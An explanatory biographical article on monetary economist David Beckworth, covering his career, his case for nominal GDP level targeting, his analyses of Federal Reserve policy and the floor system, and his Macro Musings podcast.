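# David Beckworth's career in monetary economics

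## From graduate school to the Mercatus Center

David Beckworth is an American monetary economist who directs the monetary policy program at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He studies how the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, chooses and pursues its goals. He became known for arguing that the Fed should stabilise total spending in dollars instead of targeting a rate of inflation. Since 2016 he has also hosted *Macro Musings*, a weekly podcast on macroeconomics. Before that, he earned a business degree and a doctorate, worked at the US Treasury and taught at universities for twelve years.

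### What the Fed aims at

Congress has given the Fed a dual mandate of price stability and maximum employment. The Fed usually pursues both goals by adjusting a short-term interest rate. A lower rate makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms tend to spend more, which supports jobs but can push up prices. Raising the rate tends to reduce spending.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces. Nominal GDP counts that output at the prices people actually paid. Real GDP strips out changes in prices, so it rises only when the economy turns out more goods and services. For small changes, the growth rates simply add:

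nominal GDP growth ≈ real GDP growth + inflation

If an economy produces 2% more and prices rise 2%, it sells about 4% more in dollars. Each dollar spent on output is income for somebody else, so nominal GDP also measures total dollar income. In an interview with Beckworth for the Hoover Institution (2025), the economist Jon Hartley said American real growth was roughly 4% a year for a long stretch after the Second World War, then 3%, and 2% in more recent decades. Nominal growth was higher by the rate of inflation.

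Under inflation targeting, a central bank announces an inflation rate and adjusts policy to hit it. The bank raises interest rates if inflation looks likely to run above target and cuts them if it looks likely to run below. Some central banks spent part of the 1980s trying to control the quantity of money, then moved to inflation targets from the early 1990s. The Fed formally adopted a 2% target in 2012.

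The same inflation rate can have two quite different causes. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 4%. If people are spending too freely, real growth might be 3% and nominal GDP growth 7%. If a supply shock, such as an oil shortage, has cut what the economy can produce, real growth might drop to zero, leaving nominal GDP growth at 4%. Higher interest rates suit the first case, but in the second they squeeze an economy that is already producing less. Beckworth told Hartley that the Fed ideally responds to inflation that comes from demand and looks past inflation that comes from supply. Much of his work concerns what happens when the Fed mistakes one for the other.

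### Training and the Treasury

Beckworth spent part of his childhood in South Africa, where his parents were missionaries, and returned to the United States in fifth or sixth grade. In a 2024 interview for *MarketPlace*, the business magazine of Southern Adventist University in Tennessee, he traced his interest in economics to the gap in wealth between the two countries. He entered Southern as a pre-medical biology student, took macroeconomics as a general requirement, and liked the course and its teacher, Cecil Rolfe, enough to switch to business. He graduated in 1994.

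Beckworth then worked for several years before starting a full-time MBA at Georgia State University. He took economics courses again there, and someone pointed out that he could do economics for a living. He studied more economics and mathematics before entering the doctoral program at the University of Georgia.

George Selgin, a monetary economist then on the Georgia faculty, introduced Beckworth to the idea of targeting nominal GDP. Beckworth told the Hoover Institution that Selgin was promoting it as a way to handle surges in productivity, not the problems that made the idea popular again after 2008. Selgin called his version the productivity norm. The economist Basil Halperin has described Selgin as Beckworth's adviser.

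William Lastrapes also sat on the doctoral committee. In his University of Georgia curriculum vitae, *William D. Lastrapes*, he lists Beckworth under other committees, separately from the students he advised. Lastrapes specialized in measuring how changes in the money supply affect output, prices and interest rates, often with vector autoregressions, statistical models in which each of several series depends on its own past and that of the others. He and Selgin wrote together repeatedly, so Beckworth trained under two people who already combined monetary history with time-series statistics. Neither Lastrapes's vita nor the biographies at Mercatus and other institutions give the dissertation's title or year.

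Near the end of his doctorate, Beckworth applied to the US Treasury, which hired him as an international economist in its office of Western Hemisphere Affairs. The office dealt with the governments of Latin America and Canada on economic and financial policy and worked with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He liked the job, but he told Southern Adventist University that he left because he realized, after his first child was born, that doing well at the Treasury would make him an absentee father. None of his published biographies include dates for the job, but it must have ended by 2004, when his first teaching appointment began.

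### Twelve years of teaching

Beckworth became an assistant professor of economics in 2004 at Andrews University, a Seventh-day Adventist institution in Michigan. His Mercatus biography omits the appointment, but it is consistent with his own count of twelve years in academia before 2016. The university's 2007–2008 bulletin still listed him on the business faculty, but the School of Business Administration's faculty list two years later did not.

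Beckworth moved to Texas State University in San Marcos as an assistant professor in the department of finance and economics. Texas State University's *Faculty* confirms the rank but gives no date. The best evidence of when he was there is his entry in RePEc, a database of economics research in which authors keep their own records. According to EconPapers' *Details about David Beckworth*, he last updated the entry on 13 March 2011, and it still listed him at Texas State.

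Beckworth next moved to Western Kentucky University, probably after that update, though no source gives the year he arrived. Simon & Schuster's *David Beckworth*, a page from the distributor of his book, lists him as an assistant professor there. Internet Scout's *Macro and Other Market Musings*, a short review of his blog, calls him an associate professor. The undated review mentions articles from the past seven years of the blog, which began in 2007, suggesting that it was written in the mid-2010s. He had tenure by the time he left in 2016.

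His early research was on whether deflation, a general fall in prices, is always harmful, a question close to Selgin's. Most economists regard deflation as a sign of trouble, with the 1930s as the standard example, but revisionists argued that its effects depend on its cause. Deflation is harmful when spending collapses, because firms sell less at lower prices and cannot cover wages and debts fixed in dollars. It can be benign when firms learn to produce more cheaply. If prices fall by 2% while output grows by 4%, dollar income still rises by about 2%, so there is money to cover those wages and debts.

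In *The Postbellum Deflation and its Lessons for Today* (2007), Beckworth examined in depth the decades after the American Civil War, when prices fell for years, to see whether they supported the case for benign deflation and what they implied for present-day monetary policy. The period suits the revisionist case because the economy grew a great deal while prices declined, but nineteenth-century price indexes are rough. RePEc's page *David Beckworth* lists Daniel Kaufmann's *Is Deflation Costly After All?* (2020) among the works that cite the article. In its subtitle, Kaufmann warns of "erroneous historical classifications". If errors in the indexes lead some years of rising prices to be classified as deflationary, and vice versa, the data understate any real difference between the two kinds of year, and deflation looks less harmful than it was.

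Selgin, Lastrapes and Lawrence White also cited the article in *Has the Fed Been a Failure?* (2012). Beckworth had returned to the subject in 2008 with a paper on supply-driven deflation and what it means for economic stability.

His most cited article in the RePEc listing, with 21 citations on EconPapers, is *One nation under the fed?* (2010), in the *Journal of Macroeconomics*. The Fed sets one policy for fifty states, but the states respond differently. A state that makes cars and machinery, which people buy on credit, would normally be affected more by a rise in interest rates than a state that relies on services. Beckworth's subtitle refers to "asymmetric effects", and he connects them to the theory of optimal currency areas, which describes when it makes sense for a group of regions to share a currency. Sharing works well if the regions boom and slump together. If they don't, workers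 must be able to move from weak regions to strong ones, or a central budget must move money from strong regions to weak ones. Beckworth applied to the dollar a question that Europeans were asking about the euro. Americans mostly take for granted that the dollar suits the whole country.

Americans move between states, and federal taxes and benefits offset part of a local slump, so unequal responses alone do not show that the states would be better off with separate currencies. RePEc lists papers citing the article that cover regional effects in Indonesia, China, Russia and the southern euro area. Beckworth later wrote a Mercatus working paper on the monetary origins of the eurozone crisis.

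Beckworth wrote two other papers with Kenneth Moon and J. Holland Toles on how monetary policy affects the interest rates borrowers pay. One, from 2010, was about corporate bond spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with the government. The other, dated 2012 in Texas State University's *Dr. Ken Moon*, was about whether monetary policy can influence long-term interest rates. This was a respectable record for an economist at a teaching-heavy university, but it was not what brought him a wider audience.

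### The blog and the book

Beckworth started a blog, *Macro and Other Market Musings*, in 2007, while he was still at Andrews. His timing was lucky, because the worst recession since the 1930s began at the end of that year, and economists who could explain it in public without waiting for journal publication found readers among journalists and officials as well as other economists. Internet Scout judged that anyone who had taken a high school economics class could follow most of what he wrote.

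At first he used the blog to apply his academic work on deflation to the crisis. In *The Failure of Deflation Orthodoxy*, a January 2009 post, he argued that the Fed had kept policy too loose between 2003 and 2005. Inflation was very low at the time, and the Fed, following the conventional view, took this as a sign of weak spending and tried to offset it. Beckworth thought the real cause was rapid productivity growth, which would mean the Fed was stimulating an economy that did not need it and feeding the imbalances behind the crisis. He called the policy an important contributor to the crisis, but not the only one.

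In support of the Fed's view, Ben Bernanke, then one of its governors, pointed out in a 2003 speech that the country was still losing jobs and that industry was running well below capacity, both of which suggest weak demand. But productivity was also growing fast at the time. Weak demand and productivity growth may each partly explain the low inflation, and the inflation figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

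Scott Sumner, a market monetarist economist and fellow blogger, thinks Beckworth's *Macro and Other Market Musings* may have been the first market monetarist blog. Market monetarists judge monetary policy by what happens to total dollar spending and what markets expect of it, and they blame the Fed for letting spending collapse in 2008. Sumner was Beckworth's friend and ally, so he is not a neutral source, but he was in a good position to know which blog came first.

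The blog brought invitations to write elsewhere. Beckworth wrote a series of opinion pieces with Ramesh Ponnuru of *National Review*, and the Cato Institute's *David Beckworth* also lists *Barron's*, *The Atlantic* and *The New Republic* among his outlets. This writing took him closer to party politics. In January 2016, he wrote in the *New York Times* defending a claim about the Fed made by Senator Ted Cruz, who was then running for president. When a reader of Sumner's blog treated this as support for Cruz, Sumner answered that Beckworth had defended only the claim that money was too tight in the autumn of 2008. Sumner said he would defend that claim too, without intending to vote for Cruz.

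The Independent Institute published *Boom and Bust Banking: The Causes and Cures of the Great Recession* in 2012. Beckworth edited the book, though Mercatus and Cato both call him its author. Simon & Schuster credits it as "Edited by David Beckworth", and other economists wrote chapters for it, including Joshua Hendrickson, who wrote about nominal income targeting. The book was a joint statement by a group of like-minded economists, and Sumner counted it among the important documents of market monetarism.

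### Mercatus

In May 2016, Sumner announced that Beckworth was giving up a tenured position to become a full-time senior research fellow in the Mercatus Center's monetary policy program (Sumner 2016, *David Beckworth will be joining the Mercatus Center*). In Beckworth's view, his blog led to op-eds and books, and then to the job offer.

Mercatus is a think tank whose scholars work in teams on subjects such as housing, fiscal policy, financial regulation and money. Beckworth described its purpose to Southern Adventist University as bridging the gap between academic ideas and practical policy. For his own team, that means working with academics and then taking the results to the Fed and Capitol Hill. The center leans toward free markets and limited government. Private donors fund it, and foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch have been prominent among them.

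The move shifted his writing from journal articles to policy briefs, working papers and formal comments on Fed proposals, aimed at people who might act on them. He also edited a second collection, on the work of Allan Meltzer, an economist who wrote a history of the Fed.

In late 2026, the Mercatus Center's page on David Beckworth lists him as a senior research fellow, director of the monetary policy program and host of *Macro Musings*. According to the page, he mainly studies the Fed's targets, tools, operating system and governance, and also works on the market for US government debt and the dollar's dominance abroad. He writes commentary under the heading *Macroeconomic Policy Nexus*.

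His other affiliations are looser. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, still lists him as an adjunct scholar at its Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives, a connection dating from his time at Western Kentucky. Mercatus does not mention it, and Cato's biography omits his directorship, so the entry may be old. The Civitas Institute at the University of Texas at Austin includes his profile among those of its fellows but gives him no title. The profile lists one article, from March 2025, on the Treasury's competing economic targets.

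## His proposals for the Federal Reserve

Beckworth favors nominal GDP (NGDP) level targeting. The Fed would announce a path for NGDP that rises by, say, 4% a year, and would steer spending back to that path after a miss in either direction. He told the Hoover Institution in January 2025 that he would love the Fed to adopt the policy fully but knows it won't. Most of his practical advice therefore treats the path as a benchmark that officials could consult while keeping their inflation target.

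### The case for a spending path

In *Facts, Fears, and Functionality of NGDP Level Targeting*, Beckworth (2019) starts from the problem that the Fed cannot tell in time whether inflation comes from too much spending or from a supply shock, because the two look alike in the monthly price figures. In 2008, high commodity prices pushed inflation up, and Fed officials held off on further easing between April and October while the economy weakened. He thinks the European Central Bank made the same mistake when it tightened in 2008 and 2011.

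With a spending target, the Fed doesn't need to diagnose what kind of shock has hit the economy. In *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review*, Beckworth (2024) gives the example of a $25 trillion economy with a 4% target, where spending rises by $1 trillion a year. Normally, half of that increase pays for higher prices and half for more output. If an oil shortage cuts real growth to 1%, inflation rises to 3%, but the Fed does nothing because spending has still grown by 4%. If real growth instead rises to 3%, inflation falls to 1%, and the Fed again does nothing. Inflation averages 2% as long as good and bad shocks roughly cancel out.

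Critics object, according to a Mercatus Center brief, that NGDP can be exactly on target while inflation is too high and output is too low by the same amount, in which case the rule would require no response. Beckworth accepts that supply shocks will cause this, but he thinks raising rates in response would be worse.

His closest real-world example is Israel, where NGDP stayed close to a steady trend from 2008 to 2018. Inflation moved in the opposite direction to real growth, topping 5% in 2009 but averaging 1.9%. The case shows that a central bank can tolerate such swings without losing control of prices. But because the Bank of Israel officially targeted inflation of 1% to 3%, we can't tell from it how people would react to an announced NGDP path.

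The argument also depends on the Fed being able to control spending. Total spending equals the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times people use each dollar in a given period. When people hoard money, velocity falls and the Fed must supply more money to keep spending steady. Beckworth found that between 1985 and 2007 each extra percentage point of growth in a narrow measure of money went with a drop of 1.06 points in velocity growth, compared with 0.24 points between 1960 and 1979. He concludes that the Fed had learned to offset swings in velocity. But economists calculate velocity by dividing NGDP by money, so money and velocity must offset each other whenever NGDP grows steadily, whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from his frequent co-author Joshua Hendrickson, who found that the Fed began responding systematically to forecasts of nominal income in the later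 period.

Beckworth wants the Federal Reserve to target the level of spending, not just its growth rate, because of how the target affects expectations. Suppose spending starts at 100 and is meant to grow 4% a year, but a recession holds it to 101 in the first year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 100 | 104 | 108.16 | 4% |
| Level target after the miss | 100 | 101 | 108.16 | 7.1% |
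| Growth target after the miss | 100 | 101 | 105.04 | 4% |

The growth target leaves spending permanently about 2.9% below the old path, which hurts anyone who borrowed expecting the higher income. Under the level target, the recession implies faster growth the next year. Households and firms that believe this have less reason to cut back, so the Fed has a smaller shortfall to make up. If they don't believe it, the Fed has to produce the 7.1% growth without the help of those expectations.

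No central bank has yet tried NGDP targeting, so that risk is real. The Richmond Fed, drawing on Milton Friedman's criticism of activist policy, argued in a 2015 brief that NGDP targeting would ultimately be destabilizing. Friedman worried that monetary policy works after long and unpredictable delays, so a correction can arrive when the economy no longer needs it. In one of Beckworth's illustrations, NGDP falls by 1% and then grows by 9.25% the next year to get back on the path. In another, the recovery takes two years, at about 6.6% a year, which looks safer but makes the promise to return to the path less immediate. The Richmond Fed did see value in using benchmark paths for nominal and real GDP to judge whether policy was too loose or too tight, which is close to what Beckworth now asks of the Fed.

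### The lost path after 2008

From the end of the Great Recession until the pandemic, nominal GDP (NGDP) grew at about 4% a year, but it started from a much lower level and never returned to its pre-recession path. Beckworth, who had edited *Boom and Bust Banking*, a book on the causes of that recession, told the Hoover Institution that more aggressive monetary and fiscal policy, together with an announced target for the level of NGDP, could have restored the earlier path. Christina Romer, a former White House economist, urged the Fed to adopt such a target in 2011.

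Beckworth estimated what inflation would have been if NGDP had returned to its trend over two, three or four years from mid-2009. He used a vector autoregression containing NGDP, core inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustainably produce. Inflation peaked at 3.8% on the two-year path and 3.2% on the four-year path. During the catch-up it averaged about 2.5%, compared with an actual 1.5%. That is a modest increase for a full recovery in spending. But Beckworth assumed the recovery, so the results don't show whether the Fed could have brought it about.

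Jon Hartley, who interviewed him for Hoover, raised the possibility of hysteresis, in which a deep recession does lasting damage to what an economy can produce. If the loss was structural, pushing spending back to the old path would mostly have raised prices. Beckworth agreed that the Fed should then lower its target path for spending. He cited the quick rebound of 2021 as evidence that policy could have closed the gap, but conceded that the rebound came partly from the end of a supply shock and that government support overshot. Reopening a closed restaurant is easier than repairing a banking system, so the comparison is weak evidence. The years of inflation below 2% in the 2010s are stronger evidence that the economy had room for more spending.

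Beckworth also connects the fall in spending to the financial crisis. Because most debts are fixed in dollars, borrowers get into trouble when incomes fall short of what they and their lenders expected. Across 21 advanced economies, he found that the countries whose NGDP stayed closest to its expected path from 2008 to 2013 had less financial distress. The shortfall in NGDP accounted for 48% to 64% of the variation in each of six measures, including bad loans and house prices. Banking crises also reduce spending, so causation could run the other way. He tested for this and found evidence that spending affects financial stability, though 21 countries in one global crisis is a small sample.

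Hartley's harder question was how the Fed could have raised spending at the zero lower bound. Beckworth had proposed an answer at a Cato Institute conference in 2019, and Beckworth (2020) set it out in the *Cato Journal*. In normal times the Fed would set its interest rate according to NGDP. Near zero it would switch to a rule devised by the economist Bennett McCallum, which works through the monetary base, the total of currency and bank reserves. In a common version,

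base growth = NGDP target − average velocity growth + ½ × (NGDP target − actual NGDP growth)

If the target were 4%, with velocity falling by 2% a year and NGDP growing by 1%, the base would grow by 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5%.

New reserves may do little if banks hold them, as banks tend to do when other safe assets also pay almost nothing. Beckworth would therefore give the Fed explicit but limited access to a standing fiscal facility, so that fiscal policy backed the monetary expansion. He acknowledged that this raises questions about how much budgetary power an elected legislature should hand to a central bank. He also pointed out that a Fed with an inflation target is equally constrained when interest rates are at zero. Its tools are just as limited in that case, but a level target requires more growth, 7.1% in the example above compared with 4% under a growth target.

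### The NGDP gap and the Fed's information

A central bank that doesn't want to announce a path can still ask whether spending is higher or lower than people had planned for. Beckworth (2020), in *The Stance of Monetary Policy*, built the NGDP gap to answer that. It uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Philadelphia Fed. For each survey date he projects NGDP over the next 20 quarters. The forecasters supply the first five quarters directly, and he derives growth in the other fifteen from their ten-year forecasts of inflation and real growth. Every quarter thus ends up with 20 earlier forecasts of its NGDP, and their average is the neutral level:

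NGDP\*ₜ = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₂₀) / 20

NGDP gap = 100 × (NGDPₜ − NGDP\*ₜ) / NGDP\*ₜ

Here Fᵢ is the forecast for quarter t made i quarters earlier. Beckworth chose five years because he assumed that within that time people can fully unwind decisions, such as a car loan or a contract, that they based on a wrong forecast.

The Mercatus Center's *Understanding a Key Measure for Macroeconomic Policy* gives a gap of 4.38% for the second quarter of 2000, near the end of the technology boom, which means that policy was too easy, and −5.53% for the last quarter of 2008, which means that it was too tight. In *The Nominal Anchor Still Holds*, Beckworth used a simpler benchmark for 2026, the growth of potential output plus 2% for inflation. NGDP was growing faster than that, a sign that the economy was running somewhat hot. Most forecasters expected the excess to fade, and their longer-term forecasts stayed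 near 4%.

The neutral level drifts toward the actual level of spending. After a long slump, forecasters lower their forecasts and the older ones drop out of the average, so the gap closes even if spending never recovers. Beckworth intends this, because contracts and plans adjust too. But it makes the gap a poor guide for a level target, which is meant to make up for past misses, and a Fed that followed the gap alone would eventually have accepted the losses of 2008.

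Another common complaint about targeting NGDP is that GDP figures come out late and the government keeps revising them. Beckworth replies that the Fed should target the forecast of NGDP and supplement it with monthly and weekly indicators. He also expects the statistics to improve once policy depends on them. Ideally, he would have a futures market in NGDP, which would show what traders expected at any moment. Scott Sumner has long proposed that the Fed run one, and Mercatus sponsored an NGDP market in 2018. Beckworth told Hartley that he didn't want to rely on an official version.

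He also argues that the usual alternative needs even more information. The Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates, responds to inflation and the output gap, but nobody can observe potential output directly. In *Nominal GDP Targeting and the Taylor Rule on an Even Playing Field*, Beckworth and Hendrickson (2020) add this problem to a standard model of the economy by having the central bank forecast the output gap from past data. They found that the Fed's forecast errors accounted for up to 13% of the fluctuations in the output gap. In their simulations, a rule based on NGDP kept both inflation and the output gap steadier than the Taylor rule. This advantage comes from the Fed's imperfect knowledge of the output gap, so it would shrink if estimates of potential output improved.

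Schibuola and Martinez, two economists at the US Treasury, took up the gap soon after he published it. In *The Expectations Gap* (2021), they adopted his benchmark to avoid relying on potential output. He later joined them to test it in *The Reliability of the Nominal GDP Expectations Gap* (Martinez, Schibuola and Beckworth 2026), which found that revisions to the gap were two to three times smaller than revisions to other measures of economic slack. Using the gap made policy rules up to 40% less volatile and significantly improved real-time forecasts of inflation since the pandemic. This answers the complaint about revisions well, although a measure that is stable over time does not necessarily show correctly how much spending the economy needs.

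The Fed would still have to estimate potential output when choosing the path for its NGDP target. Over the long run, inflation equals the target growth rate of NGDP minus the growth rate of potential output. With a 4% target, inflation will average 2% if the economy can grow by 2% a year, but 3% if it can grow by only 1%. Some supporters would reset the target every few years, while George Selgin would let inflation drift. Using official estimates of potential output, Beckworth calculated that a fixed 5% target since 1960 would have produced trend inflation averaging 1.96%, with a low of 0.25% in 1967 and a high of 4% in 2010. He calls this well anchored, but many people would object to 4%. He told Hartley that he favored gradual updates based on consensus estimates. These would bring back some of the guesswork that a spending target was supposed to remove, though a mistake in a slow annual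 update does less damage than one in every interest-rate decision.

### Explaining the inflation of 2021–22

Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter*, blamed the inflation that followed the pandemic on too much spending. Many other economists blamed it mainly on disrupted supply chains, a sudden shift in demand toward goods, and the war in Ukraine. Beckworth and Horan began with a method that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had used, which splits excess spending into excess prices and excess output. At the end of 2022, NGDP was 9.14% above a path based on potential output and 2% inflation. Prices accounted for 7.75 percentage points of that and output for 1.11.

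This shows where the money went but not what started the inflation. So they estimated a vector autoregression on quarterly data from 1950 to 2024 with three variables: output growth, the output gap and inflation. They separated the shocks by assuming that only a permanent supply shock could change the level of output for good, while demand shocks and temporary supply shocks could move it for a while. They then used the model to divide the difference between actual and forecast inflation among the three kinds of shock.

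| Year | Actual inflation | Forecast | Due to demand | Due to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.52% | 1.92% | 1.61 points | 0.98 points |
| 2022 | 7.09% | 2.03% | 4.40 points | 0.64 points |
| 2023 | 3.60% | 2.11% | 2.51 points | −0.99 points |

Demand thus explains about 62% of the excess in 2021 and 87% in 2022. Other researchers attribute more of the inflation to supply. According to Liberty Street Economics (2022), a New York Fed blog, inflation at the end of 2021 would have been 6% instead of 9% without supply bottlenecks. The St. Louis Fed's *Supply, Demand and the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge* (2025) attributed most of the initial rise to demand but found that past supply shocks contributed more in late 2021 and 2022, when Beckworth and Horan estimate that supply's role shrank.

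The studies differ in how they measure inflation and in what they count as a cause. Suppose a shortage of cars raises car prices, and the Fed and Congress keep total spending high enough for people to pay more for cars without cutting back elsewhere. Beckworth and Horan think the shortage determined which prices rose, while the extra spending allowed the average to rise. Others would call that supply-driven inflation, since it would not have occurred without the shortage. The example doesn't favor either label, but the amount of excess spending supports Beckworth's view on policy. By the end of 2021, NGDP was already $1.25 trillion above the path, and the gap kept growing.

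### From average inflation targeting and back

The Fed had adopted flexible average inflation targeting (FAIT) just before this, after a 2019–20 review that followed years of inflation below 2%. It promised to follow periods of low inflation with inflation moderately above 2%, but did not promise to offset high inflation. It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment, rather than to deviations in either direction, as it had before.

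Beckworth welcomed the makeup policy, which brought decades of research on the zero lower bound into the Fed's official strategy, but he objected that both changes leaned toward higher inflation. In the 2024 brief he wrote that FAIT failed the "stress test" of 2021–22 and that the Fed effectively abandoned it in early 2022. Richard Clarida, who helped design FAIT as the Fed's vice chair, distinguishes the framework from the guidance the Fed issued under it. That guidance kept rates at zero until both inflation had reached 2% and employment had reached its maximum. The guidance seems to explain much of the delay in raising rates, but it was a natural way to carry out a strategy that addressed only shortfalls.

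An NGDP path would have given an earlier warning. Beckworth found that the monthly consensus forecasts available in the spring of 2021 already showed NGDP rising above its pre-pandemic trend by the end of the year. If the Fed had followed those forecasts, it would probably have started to tighten in late spring or early summer, but it did not begin raising rates until March 2022.

By the time of the next review, Beckworth feared that the Fed would overcorrect. Chair Jerome Powell had said in November 2024 that his base case was a policy that did not promise to make up for past misses. In the Hoover interview two months later, Beckworth urged officials to keep some form of makeup policy. He wanted them to drop the language about shortfalls, treat employment symmetrically, and use NGDP forecasts as a cross-check. He was willing to keep the one-sided promise on inflation, even though his own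 brief had called for symmetry. He accepted Ben Bernanke's argument that if a supply shock has raised prices, forcing inflation below 2% afterwards would hurt an already weak economy. He added that an NGDP target deals with that problem without the asymmetry.

Other economists supported the cross-check. Peter Ireland of Boston College, in his chapter of *Finishing the Job, Risks Ahead* (2025), pointed out that a single Fed official could start citing NGDP growth in speeches without waiting for colleagues to agree on a rule.

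In August 2025 the Fed returned to flexible inflation targeting, dropping the makeup promise and the reference to shortfalls. Beckworth had wanted the change on employment, but he cared more about keeping the makeup promise. Ireland and two other economists discussed the reversal with him in the podcast episode *Bryan Cutsinger, Peter Ireland, and Will Luther on Lessons Learned* (May 2026).

Few officials would have wanted to follow a strict level target at the end of 2024, when Beckworth and Horan estimated that NGDP was 11.91%, or about $3.2 trillion, above their path. To return to that path, the Fed would have had to allow no growth in dollar spending for nearly three years. In 2019 Beckworth had called the difficulty of correcting an overshoot more academic than practical, because spending since the 1980s had usually fallen below its trend. He also argued that a credible target would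 prevent large overshoots. That may be right, but a country that adopts the target after an overshoot would still need to decide whether to reverse it. In his 2026 post, he supported the Fed's decision to leave rates unchanged and wait.

### The floor system

Beckworth also wants to change how the Fed controls interest rates. Banks keep deposits at the Fed, called reserves, and use them to pay one another. Before 2008 reserves were scarce. Banks that ran short borrowed overnight from banks that had extra, and the Fed moved the interest rate on those loans by adding or removing small amounts of reserves. It has since created so many reserves that such changes have almost no effect on the rate. The Fed now uses a floor system, in which it pays interest on reserves so that banks have little reason to lend to one another for less. Its overnight reverse repo facility offers a return to lenders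 outside the banking system, which helps keep market rates from falling below the floor.

Supporters of the floor system value it because the Fed can change the amount of reserves without moving the interest rate. In a panic, the Fed can supply strained banks with large amounts of cash without loosening monetary policy for everyone else. Under the older system, an injection of that size would have pushed the rate down. Supporters also expected the floor system to be simple to run, though Beckworth told the Hoover Institution that it had been harder than many of them expected.

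He thinks the same separation, which lets the Fed buy bonds without changing interest rates, may tempt politicians to ask it to buy bonds for a border wall or a Green New Deal. The floor system has also greatly shrunk the market for overnight loans between banks. Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank told him that the ECB wanted to revive that market because banks that lend without collateral have to check whether the borrower is sound. This helps in calm times, but in 2008 banks stopped trusting one another and the market seized up, which is a large part of why central banks began supplying so many reserves.

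Beckworth doesn't expect the Fed to return to the tiny reserves of 2007. In 2026 he wrote about two possible compromises, in the posts "Lean, Mean, and Norwegian" and "An Aussie Way Forward for the Fed". Norway gives each bank a quota. As Norges Bank's *The management of bank reserves* explains, reserves up to the quota earn the central bank's main policy rate. Reserves above it earn less, so a bank with too many gains by lending them to one that has room in its quota. The Reserve Bank of Australia has been moving to a system of regularly offering to lend reserves against collateral at a set price, with banks deciding how much to borrow. Norway's method does more to revive lending between banks, but it depends on their willingness to deal with each other. Australia's would hold up better in a panic, because a bank that other banks no longer trusted could still borrow from the central bank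 if it had good collateral.

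## The Macro Musings podcast

Beckworth launched *Macro Musings* on 11 April 2016 as part of the Mercatus Center's new monetary policy program, a month before Scott Sumner announced his full-time move to Mercatus. He told the Hoover Institution that he had seen a "missing market" for a podcast on macroeconomics and financial regulation, but that his colleagues doubted it would find an audience. In the *Macro Musings 2024 Retrospective*, he named Tyler Cowen, the economist who leads Mercatus, and Dan Rothschild among the doubters, but Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, carried the launch announcement.

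Sumner, the first guest, discussed his book on the Great Depression and what the Fed got wrong in 2008. He wrote on the economics website Econlib (2016) that the podcast was modeled on *EconTalk*, Russ Roberts's series of long interviews with economists. Beckworth's launch post, *A New Podcast on Macroeconomics* (2016), listed six more guests he had already recorded: the economists John Taylor, John Cochrane, Miles Kimball and George Selgin, and the journalists Cardiff Garcia and Ramesh Ponnuru. Their topics included negative interest rates, the eurozone crisis, Japan's attempt to escape deflation, and the fiscal theory of the price level, which holds that government budgets help determine prices.

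### Format and subjects

A new episode comes out every Monday and usually runs about an hour. Beckworth tends to open by asking how the guest got into economics, then discusses the guest's research or speeches, which he reads beforehand. Mercatus publishes a lightly edited transcript of each conversation.

The podcast app Castbox listed 539 episodes of the Mercatus Center's *Macro Musings with David Beckworth* in early March 2026. At one episode a week, the total would have been close to 580 by the end of November.

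The podcast has moved a long way from the causes of the Great Recession. The Mercatus Center's *Macro Musings with David Beckworth* feed has notes on 19 episodes released between 27 July and 30 November 2026. At least nine covered central banks' balance sheets or the way they control interest rates. Eight covered payments or stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Others covered trading in US government debt, the history of bond markets and the dollar's place in the world. None of the notes mention NGDP, the subject for which Beckworth became known.

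The guests have become more senior too. Presidents of the Fed's regional banks had appeared since at least 2017, but Erik Thedéen of Sweden's Riksbank became the first sitting head of a national central bank to appear in September 2026. John Rolle of the Central Bank of The Bahamas followed two weeks later and discussed the Sand Dollar, the country's digital currency. Some guests return often. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute made his eleventh appearance in August 2026, and Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor who also chaired President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, made his third in September.

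### James Bullard, 2017

Beckworth interviewed James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, in the spring of 2017. According to the Mercatus Center's transcript, *James Bullard on Life as a Fed Bank President and Monetary Policy*, Beckworth first asked about Bullard's career and what drives inflation. He then said that two of Bullard's economists had just corrected his belief that the Fed targeted core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Bullard said the official target covers all prices because people have to pay for gasoline and food. When Beckworth asked whether officials really cared less about core inflation than he had supposed, Bullard replied that they did care about it but shouldn't.

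Beckworth then turned to level targeting. Though he was a serving official, Bullard said he had come around to targeting the price level or NGDP, partly because of his own research. But when Beckworth asked whether the public and Congress would accept 3% or 4% inflation after years below 2%, Bullard said they weren't ready for it, because people would see higher prices and conclude that the Fed was failing. He also feared that those who simply wanted more inflation would take advantage of the change.

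Beckworth answered that an NGDP target would be easier to sell because the Fed could talk about steady growth in people's dollar incomes instead of prices. He then asked whether officials would be more open to a level target if they could start from scratch. Bullard said the idea might be the wave of the future, but "it remains in the future I think today." He granted that it had more sympathy than a few years earlier, but not enough for serious discussion.

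Beckworth and Bullard agreed most closely on debt. If the economy produces 2% less than expected and the Fed keeps NGDP on its path, prices rise 2% more than expected. Borrowers' dollar incomes hold up on average, so they can still make their fixed payments, but the dollars lenders get back buy 2% less. Lenders therefore share the loss, much as they would if they owned a stake in the borrowers' income. Bullard at first doubted that this result, from work by the economist Kevin Sheedy, would hold in a model with more varied households, but he built such a model and found that it did.

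Beckworth had less success with his next argument, that an NGDP target would spare the Fed from estimating the output gap. He cited Athanasios Orphanides, who showed that bad estimates of the gap misled the Fed in the 1970s. Bullard agreed about the estimates but added that policymakers had also taken years to notice that productivity growth slowed in 1973. A fixed NGDP target would turn a lasting slowdown into higher inflation, so the Fed would still have to track the economy's underlying trend. Beckworth moved on to the Fed's balance sheet without answering this serious objection. He has since said that he would update the target gradually.

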